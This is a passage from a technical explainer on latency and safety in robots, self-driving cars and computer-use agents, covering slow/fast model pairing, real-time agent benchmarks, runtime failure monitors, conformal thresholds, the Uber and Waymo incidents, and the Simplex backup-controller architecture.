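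Real-time chunking did much worse in this test than in Black and colleagues' tests on real robots. Agouzoul used a different model and ran each 50-move chunk to the end, so the results are hard to compare. But A2C2's lead makes sense given the blind spot, since its small network uses new images while the robot is still carrying out a chunk.

Other successors try to make better use of each model run. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts what the robot will see when its moves begin and gives the model that prediction instead of the old image. *React When You Need To* (2026) runs the model when the scene changes, rather than at a fixed rate. Neither can predict an event that comes without warning, such as a hand reaching in from outside the camera's view. A smooth chunk can also contain a movement the robot can't safely carry out, so something else has to check it.

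### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Another approach splits the work between two models. A large, slow model interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a summary, usually a list of numbers, to a small, fast one. The small model combines the latest summary with new sensor data to choose each movement, without waiting for the large model. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) runs the two as separate processes, so developers can enlarge the slow model with almost no drop in the control rate.

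In Helix, made by the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, the slow model has about 7 billion parameters and the fast one 80 million, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives rates for two research systems, Hume and Fast-in-Slow, and *NebulaVLA* (2026) reports its own:

| System | Slow model, runs per second | Fast model, runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 | 200 |
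| Hume | 4 | 90 |
| Fast-in-Slow | about 5.5 | 21.9 |
| *NebulaVLA* | about 10 | about 20 |

Some cars use the same arrangement. *ProAct* (2026) describes DriveVLM-Dual, which combines a fast driving system with a slower vision-language model that interprets the scene and plans further ahead.

Helix's fast model chooses about 25 movements for every summary it receives from the slow model. If someone moves the cup that the robot is reaching for, the arm can keep its balance and avoid a bump while still following an outdated goal. *UniFS* (2026) warns that the fast model drifts off task if the slow one updates too rarely, while frequent updates cancel the savings in computing time. *Fast-in-Slow* tests ratios from 1:1 to 1:8 and settles on one slow update for every four fast ones.

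Wen and colleagues tested a similar pair of models in their games that don't wait for the player. In their system, AgileThinker, one language model plans at length while another chooses a move before each deadline. The second model can read the first one's unfinished reasoning, so it doesn't have to wait for a complete plan. When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.58, while a planner working alone lost nearly all of its score. On hard games, AgileThinker scored 0.50, well above a fast model alone. Designers have to divide the time well between the two models, because a fast model with too few tokens can't finish choosing a move.

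### Passing on the hard cases

A *model cascade* runs the large model only when the small one is unsure. *IDK Cascades* (2017), from the Berkeley group, adds an "I don't know" answer to an image classifier. A small extra classifier learns when the first one is likely to be wrong. If the answer is "I don't know", the system passes the image to the next, more accurate model.

If the quick model takes time t₁, the slow one takes t₂, and the quick model passes on a share p of cases, the average time is:

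t₁ + p·t₂

If the fast model takes 10 milliseconds, the slow model takes 100, and the fast model passes on one case in five, the average is 30 milliseconds. However, each hard case takes 110 milliseconds, longer than running the slow model alone. A cascade therefore improves the average but worsens the tail latency. This suits an online service that sorts millions of images. In a car, the confusing scenes may be the ones with the shortest deadlines, so the car needs a safe action it can take while the slow model runs.

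A cascade also fails if the fast model is confidently wrong, because it never passes the case to the slower one. *When to Ask for Help* describes a robot system called System Switch, in which a fast model defers to a slower reasoning model when its confidence is low. The benefit depended on how well the fast model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### On board or in the cloud

Developers also have to decide where the large model runs. A server can use a more powerful processor than a robot can carry, but images and commands have to travel over a network. Agouzoul lists estimated delays for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a robot that needs 50 commands per second:

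| Where the model runs | Delay | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server, 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Cloud, fast wired connection | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| Cloud, 4G and slow connection | 273.4 ms | 13 |

Real delays are probably longer than estimated. The same estimates give 31.1 milliseconds for a desktop RTX 4090, but Black and colleagues report that π0 spends 46 milliseconds on that card before it begins to generate moves. The ranking of the options is more reliable than the exact times. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) concludes that a server usually beats the robot's own processor unless the connection is very poor.

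*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared four models and found that latency was up to about three times lower on nearby servers than on the robot's own computer. It also cites a finding that running the model on board can cut the robot's operating time per charge by up to 45%.

A fast connection can still be unreliable. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that needs a command from a cloud model every 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, which leaves at most 30 for the network and image transfer, so even a small network delay can make the command late.

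A robot with a full one-second action chunk can keep working for a second without a connection, but it can't respond to anything new in that time. After that, an arm on a fixed base can usually hold its position, while a walking robot may fall if nothing controls its balance. Helix 02, Figure AI's later system, has a separate balance controller that sends 1,000 commands per second, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*. Black and colleagues cite a network delay of 13 milliseconds for π0 on a perfect wired connection, and Helix 02's balance controller would send 13 commands in that time.

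Balance, stopping and reactions to nearby people have to be controlled on the robot, because their deadlines are shorter than a likely interruption in the connection. When a slow model is paired with a fast one, the slow model can run elsewhere if the fast one has something safe to do when updates stop. Figure AI avoids the problem by running perception, movement and reasoning on board.

### Agents in a world that keeps changing

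Language-model agents that use computers have the same problem, often with much longer delays. Most tests don't reveal it because the task pauses until the agent acts. Several benchmarks from 2026 run the same tasks with and without this pause.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, solved 9% of them at normal speed. It solved 48% when the games ran 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each of its decisions. Since only the speed changed, most of its failures at normal speed came from responding too slowly. One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed.

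The ranking of models can also change when the environment doesn't pause. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.5.

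More time can help a model survive longer, but it may not be enough for the model to complete its task. In *LiveCraft* (2026), agents play in an open world that they see through screenshots. Pausing the world cut Claude Opus 5.5's deaths per hour of game time from 8.2 to 3.6, but no agent completed a stage at any speed.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Realtime-Bench* that agents' results also depend on the kind of task. On timed web tasks, such as bidding in an auction, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 7% for human volunteers, possibly because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. In games, the humans succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. The humans acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

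### When longer reasoning helps

Tang and colleagues ran six models with low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning helped all six when the task paused, but the results were mixed when it kept running. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, for example, rose from 42% to 58% with the task paused but fell from 16% to 8% with it running. In one board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move.

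A model's delay depends partly on the company's servers, so the group also ran a version in which time advanced by one second for every 64 tokens the model produced. More reasoning still lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate, from 44% to 30%, but it raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. The rates are based on 50 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Aggarwal and Welleck found that more reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra more when it had more time. At normal speed, the model solved 8% of the games with low reasoning effort and 9% with very high effort. When the games ran 64 times slower, it solved 42% with low effort and 57% with very high effort.

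Removing reasoning altogether can make a model faster but less accurate. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tested models on decisions that have to change as new text arrives. Without reasoning, the model Terra responded 0.77 seconds sooner, stayed accurate and improved its timed score. Another model, Luna, responded 1.13 seconds sooner, but its accuracy without time limits dropped by 46 points and its timed score also fell.

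Models can also learn to use limited time better. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model on two games that kept running and gave it new observations while it reasoned. The games gradually sped up during training. In Snake, with 50 tokens per game step, a model trained on games that paused while it reasoned scored 0.02. Training on running games raised the score to 0.55, and the full method reached 0.85. Across both games, the method also beat a model trained to act without reasoning, so some reasoning was useful even under the tightest limit. They tested only one small model on two simple games, and a model would need similar training for other tasks.

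A slow model can also do its reasoning in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections while the game was paused, and write short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's score on new tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, without any help during play. In a one-round test, instructions based only on reviewing the failures, without trying out corrections, gave no improvement.

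GPT-6 Astra found a similar solution when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. It wrote small programs that monitored the screen and acted between the model's responses, including one that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. This raised its success rate from 9% to 31%. The approach works only when the model can anticipate what the program will need to recognize and do.

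## How can a system tell that it has met something it was not built for?

A system in a situation that nobody anticipated first has to detect that it was not built for it. A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when an assumption or safety condition is about to fail. Most monitors calculate a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. A more sensitive threshold leads to fewer *misses*, where the monitor raises no alarm about a real problem, but more *false alarms*, where it raises one when nothing is wrong.

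### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. A generative model can instead estimate how probable an image is, but the estimate can be badly wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such models on small photos of animals and vehicles. The models gave pictures of house numbers higher probabilities than the photos they were trained on. The pixel values in the house-number pictures are closer to the average, which raised their estimated probability regardless of what the pictures showed.

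The model's own confidence is easier to monitor, since a classifier already gives a probability for each answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that this probability tends to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar images, which makes it a useful baseline. However, relying on it is unsafe because a common type of network becomes almost completely certain of its answer when an input is far enough from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved.

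Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and watch for disagreement. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on increasingly distorted data. Groups of networks generally performed best, but every method's confidence estimates got worse as the distortion grew. Five networks also need about five times the computing of one, which is hard to provide in a car that must decide quickly. And if all five learned the same categories, they can agree on the same wrong answer for something like the burning car in Waymo's example, which would fit none of those categories.

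Disagreement between successive plans is another signal. A robot that plans 50 moves and carries out 25 before planning again has two plans for the next 25. If they differ greatly although the scene has hardly changed, the model may be unable to handle the situation. A monitor could likewise have counted how often the Uber software changed its classification, without knowing which classification was right. But a robot can also change its plan for good reasons or consistently follow a bad one.

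A monitor can check physical quantities that don't depend on what the model recognizes, for example by comparing the car's stopping distance with the clear distance ahead. At 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 38 meters to stop. With a clear view of 40 meters, it has about 2 meters to spare. If oil on the road halves its braking, it needs about 71 meters. The car can detect this only after it starts to brake, by comparing the braking it commanded with how quickly it slows down. The monitor can also miss a freeway lane closed for construction, because the lane may be empty for hundreds of meters.

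### Unusual inputs and failing tasks

An unusual input often does no harm. A robot that learned to fold white towels may fold a purple one well, and an alarm would only interrupt it. The robot can also fail when nothing is unusual, such as when it drops an ordinary towel on an ordinary table because its grip was slightly off.

Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch, not by how many unfamiliar inputs they detect. In their experiments, a monitor could be very good at detecting unfamiliar images and still miss many of the model's errors. The monitor that was best at detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors.

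Sometimes every part of a scene is familiar and only the combination is misleading. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) give two examples, a truck carrying traffic lights and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. A car's detector may recognize the lights correctly and with high confidence, and the car may then brake for them on an open road. The group gave a language model a description of what the car had detected and asked whether anything could cause trouble. This uses general knowledge that a comparison of images lacks, but it takes longer and depends on the description, so the language model can't consider anything the detector leaves out.

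### Failure detectors for robots

Recent detectors for robot arms mostly try to predict whether the task will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector designed to ignore harmless novelty. It calculates one score for how unfamiliar the camera images are and another for how widely the robot's possible next moves vary. To measure familiarity, the developers train a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on normal data. The copy is poor on inputs unlike those data, so a larger error indicates a less familiar input.

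FIPER raises an alarm only if its scores for unfamiliar input and uncertain planned moves both stay high over a short period. A purple towel raises the first score, but the robot carries on if the model's planned moves remain clear. Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Because the alarm requires both signals, it will not go off when a robot is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object.

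Sentinel, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), takes the opposite approach and raises an alarm if either of two detectors finds a problem. One samples many possible plans and measures how much their overall spread changes from one moment to the next. Comparing whole sets of plans avoids false alarms when the robot could go either over or under an obstacle. This check is quick and catches erratic movement. The other detector uses a vision-language model to assess, from a series of images, whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a robot that moves smoothly but keeps doing the wrong thing. The combination detected 18% more failures than either detector alone. The vision-language model is slow, so Sentinel uses it only for failures that develop slowly.

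Developers also have to decide whether to train a detector on failures. FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), learns only from successful attempts, so developers don't have to make a robot fail in every possible way. SAFE, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), learns from both successes and failures. It uses the internal numbers of a vision-language-action model to estimate how likely an attempt is to fail. In tests on tasks absent from its training data, patterns linked to failure carried over from one task to another. This matters for general-purpose robots, because nobody can collect failures for every instruction a user might give. The tests are weaker evidence that SAFE would work on a new type of robot or detect a new type of accident.

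Language models can also help without being part of the fast loop. In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model writes a short program that checks conditions on the task, such as whether a pan stays level while the robot carries it. The program then tracks the relevant points and surfaces in real time. Under severe disturbances, robots had a 28.7% higher success rate and took 31.8% less time with this method than with the comparison methods. Like GPT-6 Astra's screen-watching programs, these programs check only the conditions the model wrote into them beforehand.

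In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use two language models to help a robot handle anomalies. A small model converts each scene description into numbers, and the system compares these with stored examples of normal operation. The system calls a larger model only if the scene looks unusual, to reason about whether it is dangerous and what to do. The quick comparison detected anomalies better than asking GPT models to reason through each scene. The larger model takes time to answer, so the robot has to keep safe options available while it waits.

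Delay makes these detectors hard to compare. Suppose a robot drops a glass four seconds into an attempt and the alarm comes at five. A test that counts whole attempts would record a correct detection, even though the alarm came too late to save the glass. A more sensitive threshold usually makes the alarm come sooner, but the detector then stops more attempts that would have succeeded. A comparison therefore has to report each detector's detection rate, false alarms and delay at the same threshold.

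### Setting the threshold

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. FIPER, FAIL-Detect and SAFE all use it. The developer runs the system n times under normal conditions and records a score for each run, with higher scores meaning more unusual. To allow false alarms in at most a share α of normal runs, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position k:

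k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the next run is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold. This holds for any score, however crude, and requires no assumption about how the scores vary.

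Very low limits on the false alarm rate require a lot of data. To promise at most one false alarm in 10,000 normal runs, the developer needs at least 9,999 normal runs for calibration. The promise also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs, the true false alarm rate of a particular threshold will usually be between 2% and 9%.

The developer also has to decide whether the limit on false alarms applies to each check or to the whole attempt. Suppose a monitor checks a robot 300 times during a task, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the checks were independent, about 95% of normal attempts would set off at least one alarm. To avoid this, the developer can calibrate on the highest score from each normal attempt, so that the limit applies to the whole attempt. FAIL-Detect instead uses a threshold that changes during the task, because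 normal scores are different when a robot is reaching into open space than when it is inserting a plug.

None of this limits how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation uses only normal runs and contains no information about how failures score. A monitor that ignored its sensors and produced random numbers could also be calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of failures.

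Limiting how many dangers a monitor misses requires examples of danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances Using Conformal Prediction*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, shows that the same ranking argument can be applied to unsafe examples. A developer who collects unsafe situations, possibly from a simulator, can set the threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of them. Roughly 20 examples are enough to keep misses to 5%. But this limit applies only to dangers that resemble the examples, so it does not cover an event nobody thought to simulate.

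The limit on false alarms also fails when conditions change, which is when a monitor is most needed. The ranking argument requires the new run to be interchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose a developer calibrates the monitor in dry weather, and rain raises the scores of normal driving by one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 26%. A change that lowers the scores would reduce false alarms but could also hide failures.

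There are partial remedies. If developers know how much more common rain is in use than in their data, they can give the rainy runs more weight, but this doesn't help with conditions that never appeared in the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes adjusting the threshold during operation. The system becomes more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each correct result, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target even as conditions change. An alarm system using this method needs a way to check afterwards whether each alarm was false. The guarantee also applies only to the long run, so it offers little assurance about the first minute in a snowstorm.

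### Limits on what a detector can learn

No amount of normal data can make a monitor reliable against every unknown danger. For any monitor that accepts 99% of normal inputs, there could be a new danger that produces only inputs the monitor accepts, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. A different monitor might catch this danger, but it could miss another for the same reason.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) showed more generally that, without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no method can guarantee better detection than chance. For a monitor that mistakenly flags 1% of familiar inputs, chance means detecting 1% of unfamiliar ones.

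*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that in several settings, adding more training data would not eventually produce the best possible detector. One difficulty is that the same image can sometimes come from either a normal or an unfamiliar source. The right answer then depends on how common the unfamiliar source is, but the training data contain no examples from that source.

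The same paper proves that learning is possible under some conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, and the family of models is flexible enough. Digital camera images are finite in number, but there are far too many to sample. These results allow for useful detectors, but they mean that each one relies on an assumption about the unknown, such as that dangerous images will differ from normal ones in the features the network has learned. A test on snow, animals and fallen cargo supports that assumption only for those three hazards.

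### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one second in 10,000 is truly novel, and the monitor catches 99% of novel seconds and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. An hour has 3,600 seconds, nearly all of them normal, so there are about 36 false alarms an hour. Truly novel seconds occur about once every 2.8 hours. The share of alarms that are real is:

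πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of seconds that are novel, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. In this example the result is about 1%.

Almost all alarms would still be false even if the detection rate rose to 100%. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake needlessly more than once every two minutes, and a person who had to check each alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

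Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of normal seconds and their errors are independent, both wrongly flag the same second only once in 10,000 normal seconds. The pair still catches 98% of novel seconds if the monitors' misses are independent too, and about half of its alarms are real. In practice, glare or heavy rain can make both monitors err at once, so the improvement is smaller.

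Waiting for the alarm to persist also helps, but a scene that causes a false alarm now will probably still cause one a second later, and the car has less room to stop after the wait. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence has fewer drawbacks. A weak alarm could make the car ease off the accelerator, which does little harm if nothing is wrong and gives the car more time to act if something is. Hard braking or a handover to a backup would require stronger evidence.

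### What a suppressed alarm cost in Tempe

When avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking, Uber's system paused for one second to filter out false alarms. The NTSB called this pause "action suppression."

Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops. The NTSB counted 37 crashes of its test vehicles in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, including 25 rear-end collisions. These figures don't show how many crashes involved unnecessary braking, since cars are also hit from behind while waiting at red lights.

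When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at about 43 mph and was about 22 meters from the woman. Without the pause, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to an estimated 18 mph. If the brakes had needed a quarter of a second to take effect, the impact speed would have been about 26 mph. The car would still have hit her if she had kept the same pace, but with much less force, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear.

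Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. According to the NTSB, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber removed the pause after the crash and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. It also improved the software's tracking of pedestrians. When the company ran the new version on the recorded sensor data, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Removing the pause could save only one second, so most of that gain came from recognizing the danger earlier, which meant the car no longer needed either a late check or a violent stop.

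### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Road construction is a familiar hazard, but its cones, signs and vehicles can be arranged in many different ways. In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's filing to the US road-safety regulator, describes the first cases. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) report the contents of a second filing, 26E086, which covers the autumn.

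| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| June 16–29 | Waymo installs the new software |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| October 1 – November 6 | At least eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again |
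| November 9 | Three more entries |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

The cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled such closures. A month later, the cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. This may mean that the car's plans were changing quickly, which a monitor could have detected, but the description is one person's impression.

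Waymo says the cars entered either because the software failed to recognize the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better detector would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, since the car may have recognized the zone and entered anyway. Waymo's flooded-road recall also involved a weak response to a detected hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars slowed when they detected water but did not stop.

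The June software addressed both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo added ways to identify planned construction in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

Wilkins reports that the November 6 update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Rivers dates those entries to November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates those entries to November 5. Either these were two groups, with the earlier one among the eight entries before the update, or one of the dates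 is wrong.

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 and announced the change on November 17. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on another freeway. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

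Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a fix when it filed the November recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall filed that day followed a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. As in the Uber crash, where the software discarded tracking history, the situation had not changed, but the software stopped acting on what it had already seen. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on November 6.

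The June filing shows that cars entered closed lanes at speed and that Waymo learned of it within days. But both the July version and NHTSA's first version of June 17 leave blank the fields for the cause and any warning. They don't state how many entries came from failed recognition and how many from wrong priorities, whether any monitor raised an alarm, or whether a car requested help from remote staff before it entered. They also don't give the time between the first sign of a closure and the entry, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an alarm would have come early enough.

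The number of closures that the cars handled correctly is also missing. Without it, the 13 entries in spring and at least 11 in autumn can't show whether the June software lowered the risk. The recalls also cover different vehicles. The June figure of 3,871 includes only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway trips, while the 4,488 vehicles in Rivers' account of the November recalls also include the sixth generation.

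The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, with seven of the entries on one day in the Bay Area. If several cars met the same closure, the first car's entry could have been used to warn the others, much as the Berkeley group wanted cars to learn from each other about an oil spill. The filing does not give the exact places or times, so it is unclear how many entries such a warning could have prevented.

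Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and properly respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the agency has set no date for a decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

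## How can a simple controller take over before it is too late?

No monitor is guaranteed to recognize every unfamiliar danger, but engineers can sometimes keep a system safe without knowing what has gone wrong, as long as a simpler controller can take over in time. *Runtime assurance* does this by monitoring a controller that has not been proven safe and overriding it when needed.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its *main controller* is capable and normally chooses the actions. Today it is often a learned model, and nobody has proved it safe. The *backup controller* is simpler and better understood. A runtime monitor checks the system at regular intervals and, if necessary, switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm.

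### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and military systems to be able to update their software safely while it was running. They describe a factory line manager who refused a small software change that would have improved the product, because an earlier change had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

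The usual safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This helps if one computer breaks, but every copy of a badly designed program makes the same mistake. Voting also makes upgrades difficult, because the old copies outvote the new ones until most have been upgraded, and after that the system follows the new version even if it has a bug. Simplex instead combines programs that may act differently, as long as each meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner, where oxygen masks work differently from the pressurized cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

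Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, but they can't verify a much faster and more complex one. They can still use the fast program if they put a small, verified component around it. This component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort does the job instead, so the final list is always correct.

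Checking that a list is sorted takes much less computation than sorting it. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500. However, in the worst case the system waits for the fast program until the time limit and then runs bubble sort, so the deadline must leave enough time for both.

Driving and flying are harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is a monitor that rejects any command that might take the system beyond what the backup can handle, and accepts all others. The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary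 controller can keep it stable.

Sha lists three conditions for a backup controller to take over safely. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers planned for. A backup that shares a processor or power supply with the complex part may not meet these conditions, however different their code is, because one hardware fault can stop both.

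### When a car has to switch

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and its backup controller brakes at a constant rate b. At speed v, the car is in the recoverable set if its gap to the obstacle, g, is at least v²/(2b). At 15 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², the gap must be at least 18.75 meters.

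If the monitor waited until the gap was exactly 18.75 meters, it could switch too late, because it checks only once every T seconds. Between two checks, the main controller could accelerate toward the obstacle. If its highest possible acceleration is a, the car could travel vT + aT²/2 before the next check and reach a speed of v + aT. The backup would then need another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup unless:

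g ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

If this condition held at the last check, the car is still in the recoverable set at the next one, whatever the main controller did in between. So the backup can always stop the car in time if the car started in a recoverable state and the measurements are correct. This holds however the main controller chooses its actions, so that controller can be a neural network or any other program.

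The threshold depends heavily on how often the monitor checks. With a = 2 m/s² and the other values as before, it is about 20.8 meters if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 29.1 meters if it checks every 0.5 seconds. The slower monitor has to take over about 8 meters earlier, so it would interrupt the main controller much more often in dense traffic, where gaps are short.

A delay in the brakes has the same effect as a longer checking interval. If the brakes take 0.25 seconds to respond, and the car could keep accelerating during that time, the threshold for the faster monitor rises from 20.8 to 25.9 meters. The assumed braking rate matters even more. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 40 meters. A monitor still set for 6 m/s² would switch at half that distance, and the car would hit the obstacle.

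A monitor can wait longer before taking over if it receives the main controller's next command in advance. For example, if the command is to hold a constant speed, the monitor can leave out the worst-case acceleration. With half-second checks, the threshold then falls from 29.1 to about 26.3 meters. This is valid only if the car carries out that command and nothing else until the next check.

For most machines there is no such simple formula. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, guarded a neural network that balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. Whether the backup can save the rod depends on two angles and two speeds of rotation. The group approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which they fitted inside it. For a state x, they calculate an instability index:

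xᵀPx

where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, where the backup takes over.

If the ellipsoid is too small, the backup takes over early, and if it extends beyond the true set, the rod could fall. The group sampled points along the edge in simulation, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no point from which the backup failed, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee there is none. Their monitor also checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, which is equivalent to leaving T out of the car's rule. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true set to make this shortcut safe, and report that it never caused a problem in their experiments.

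### Handing control back

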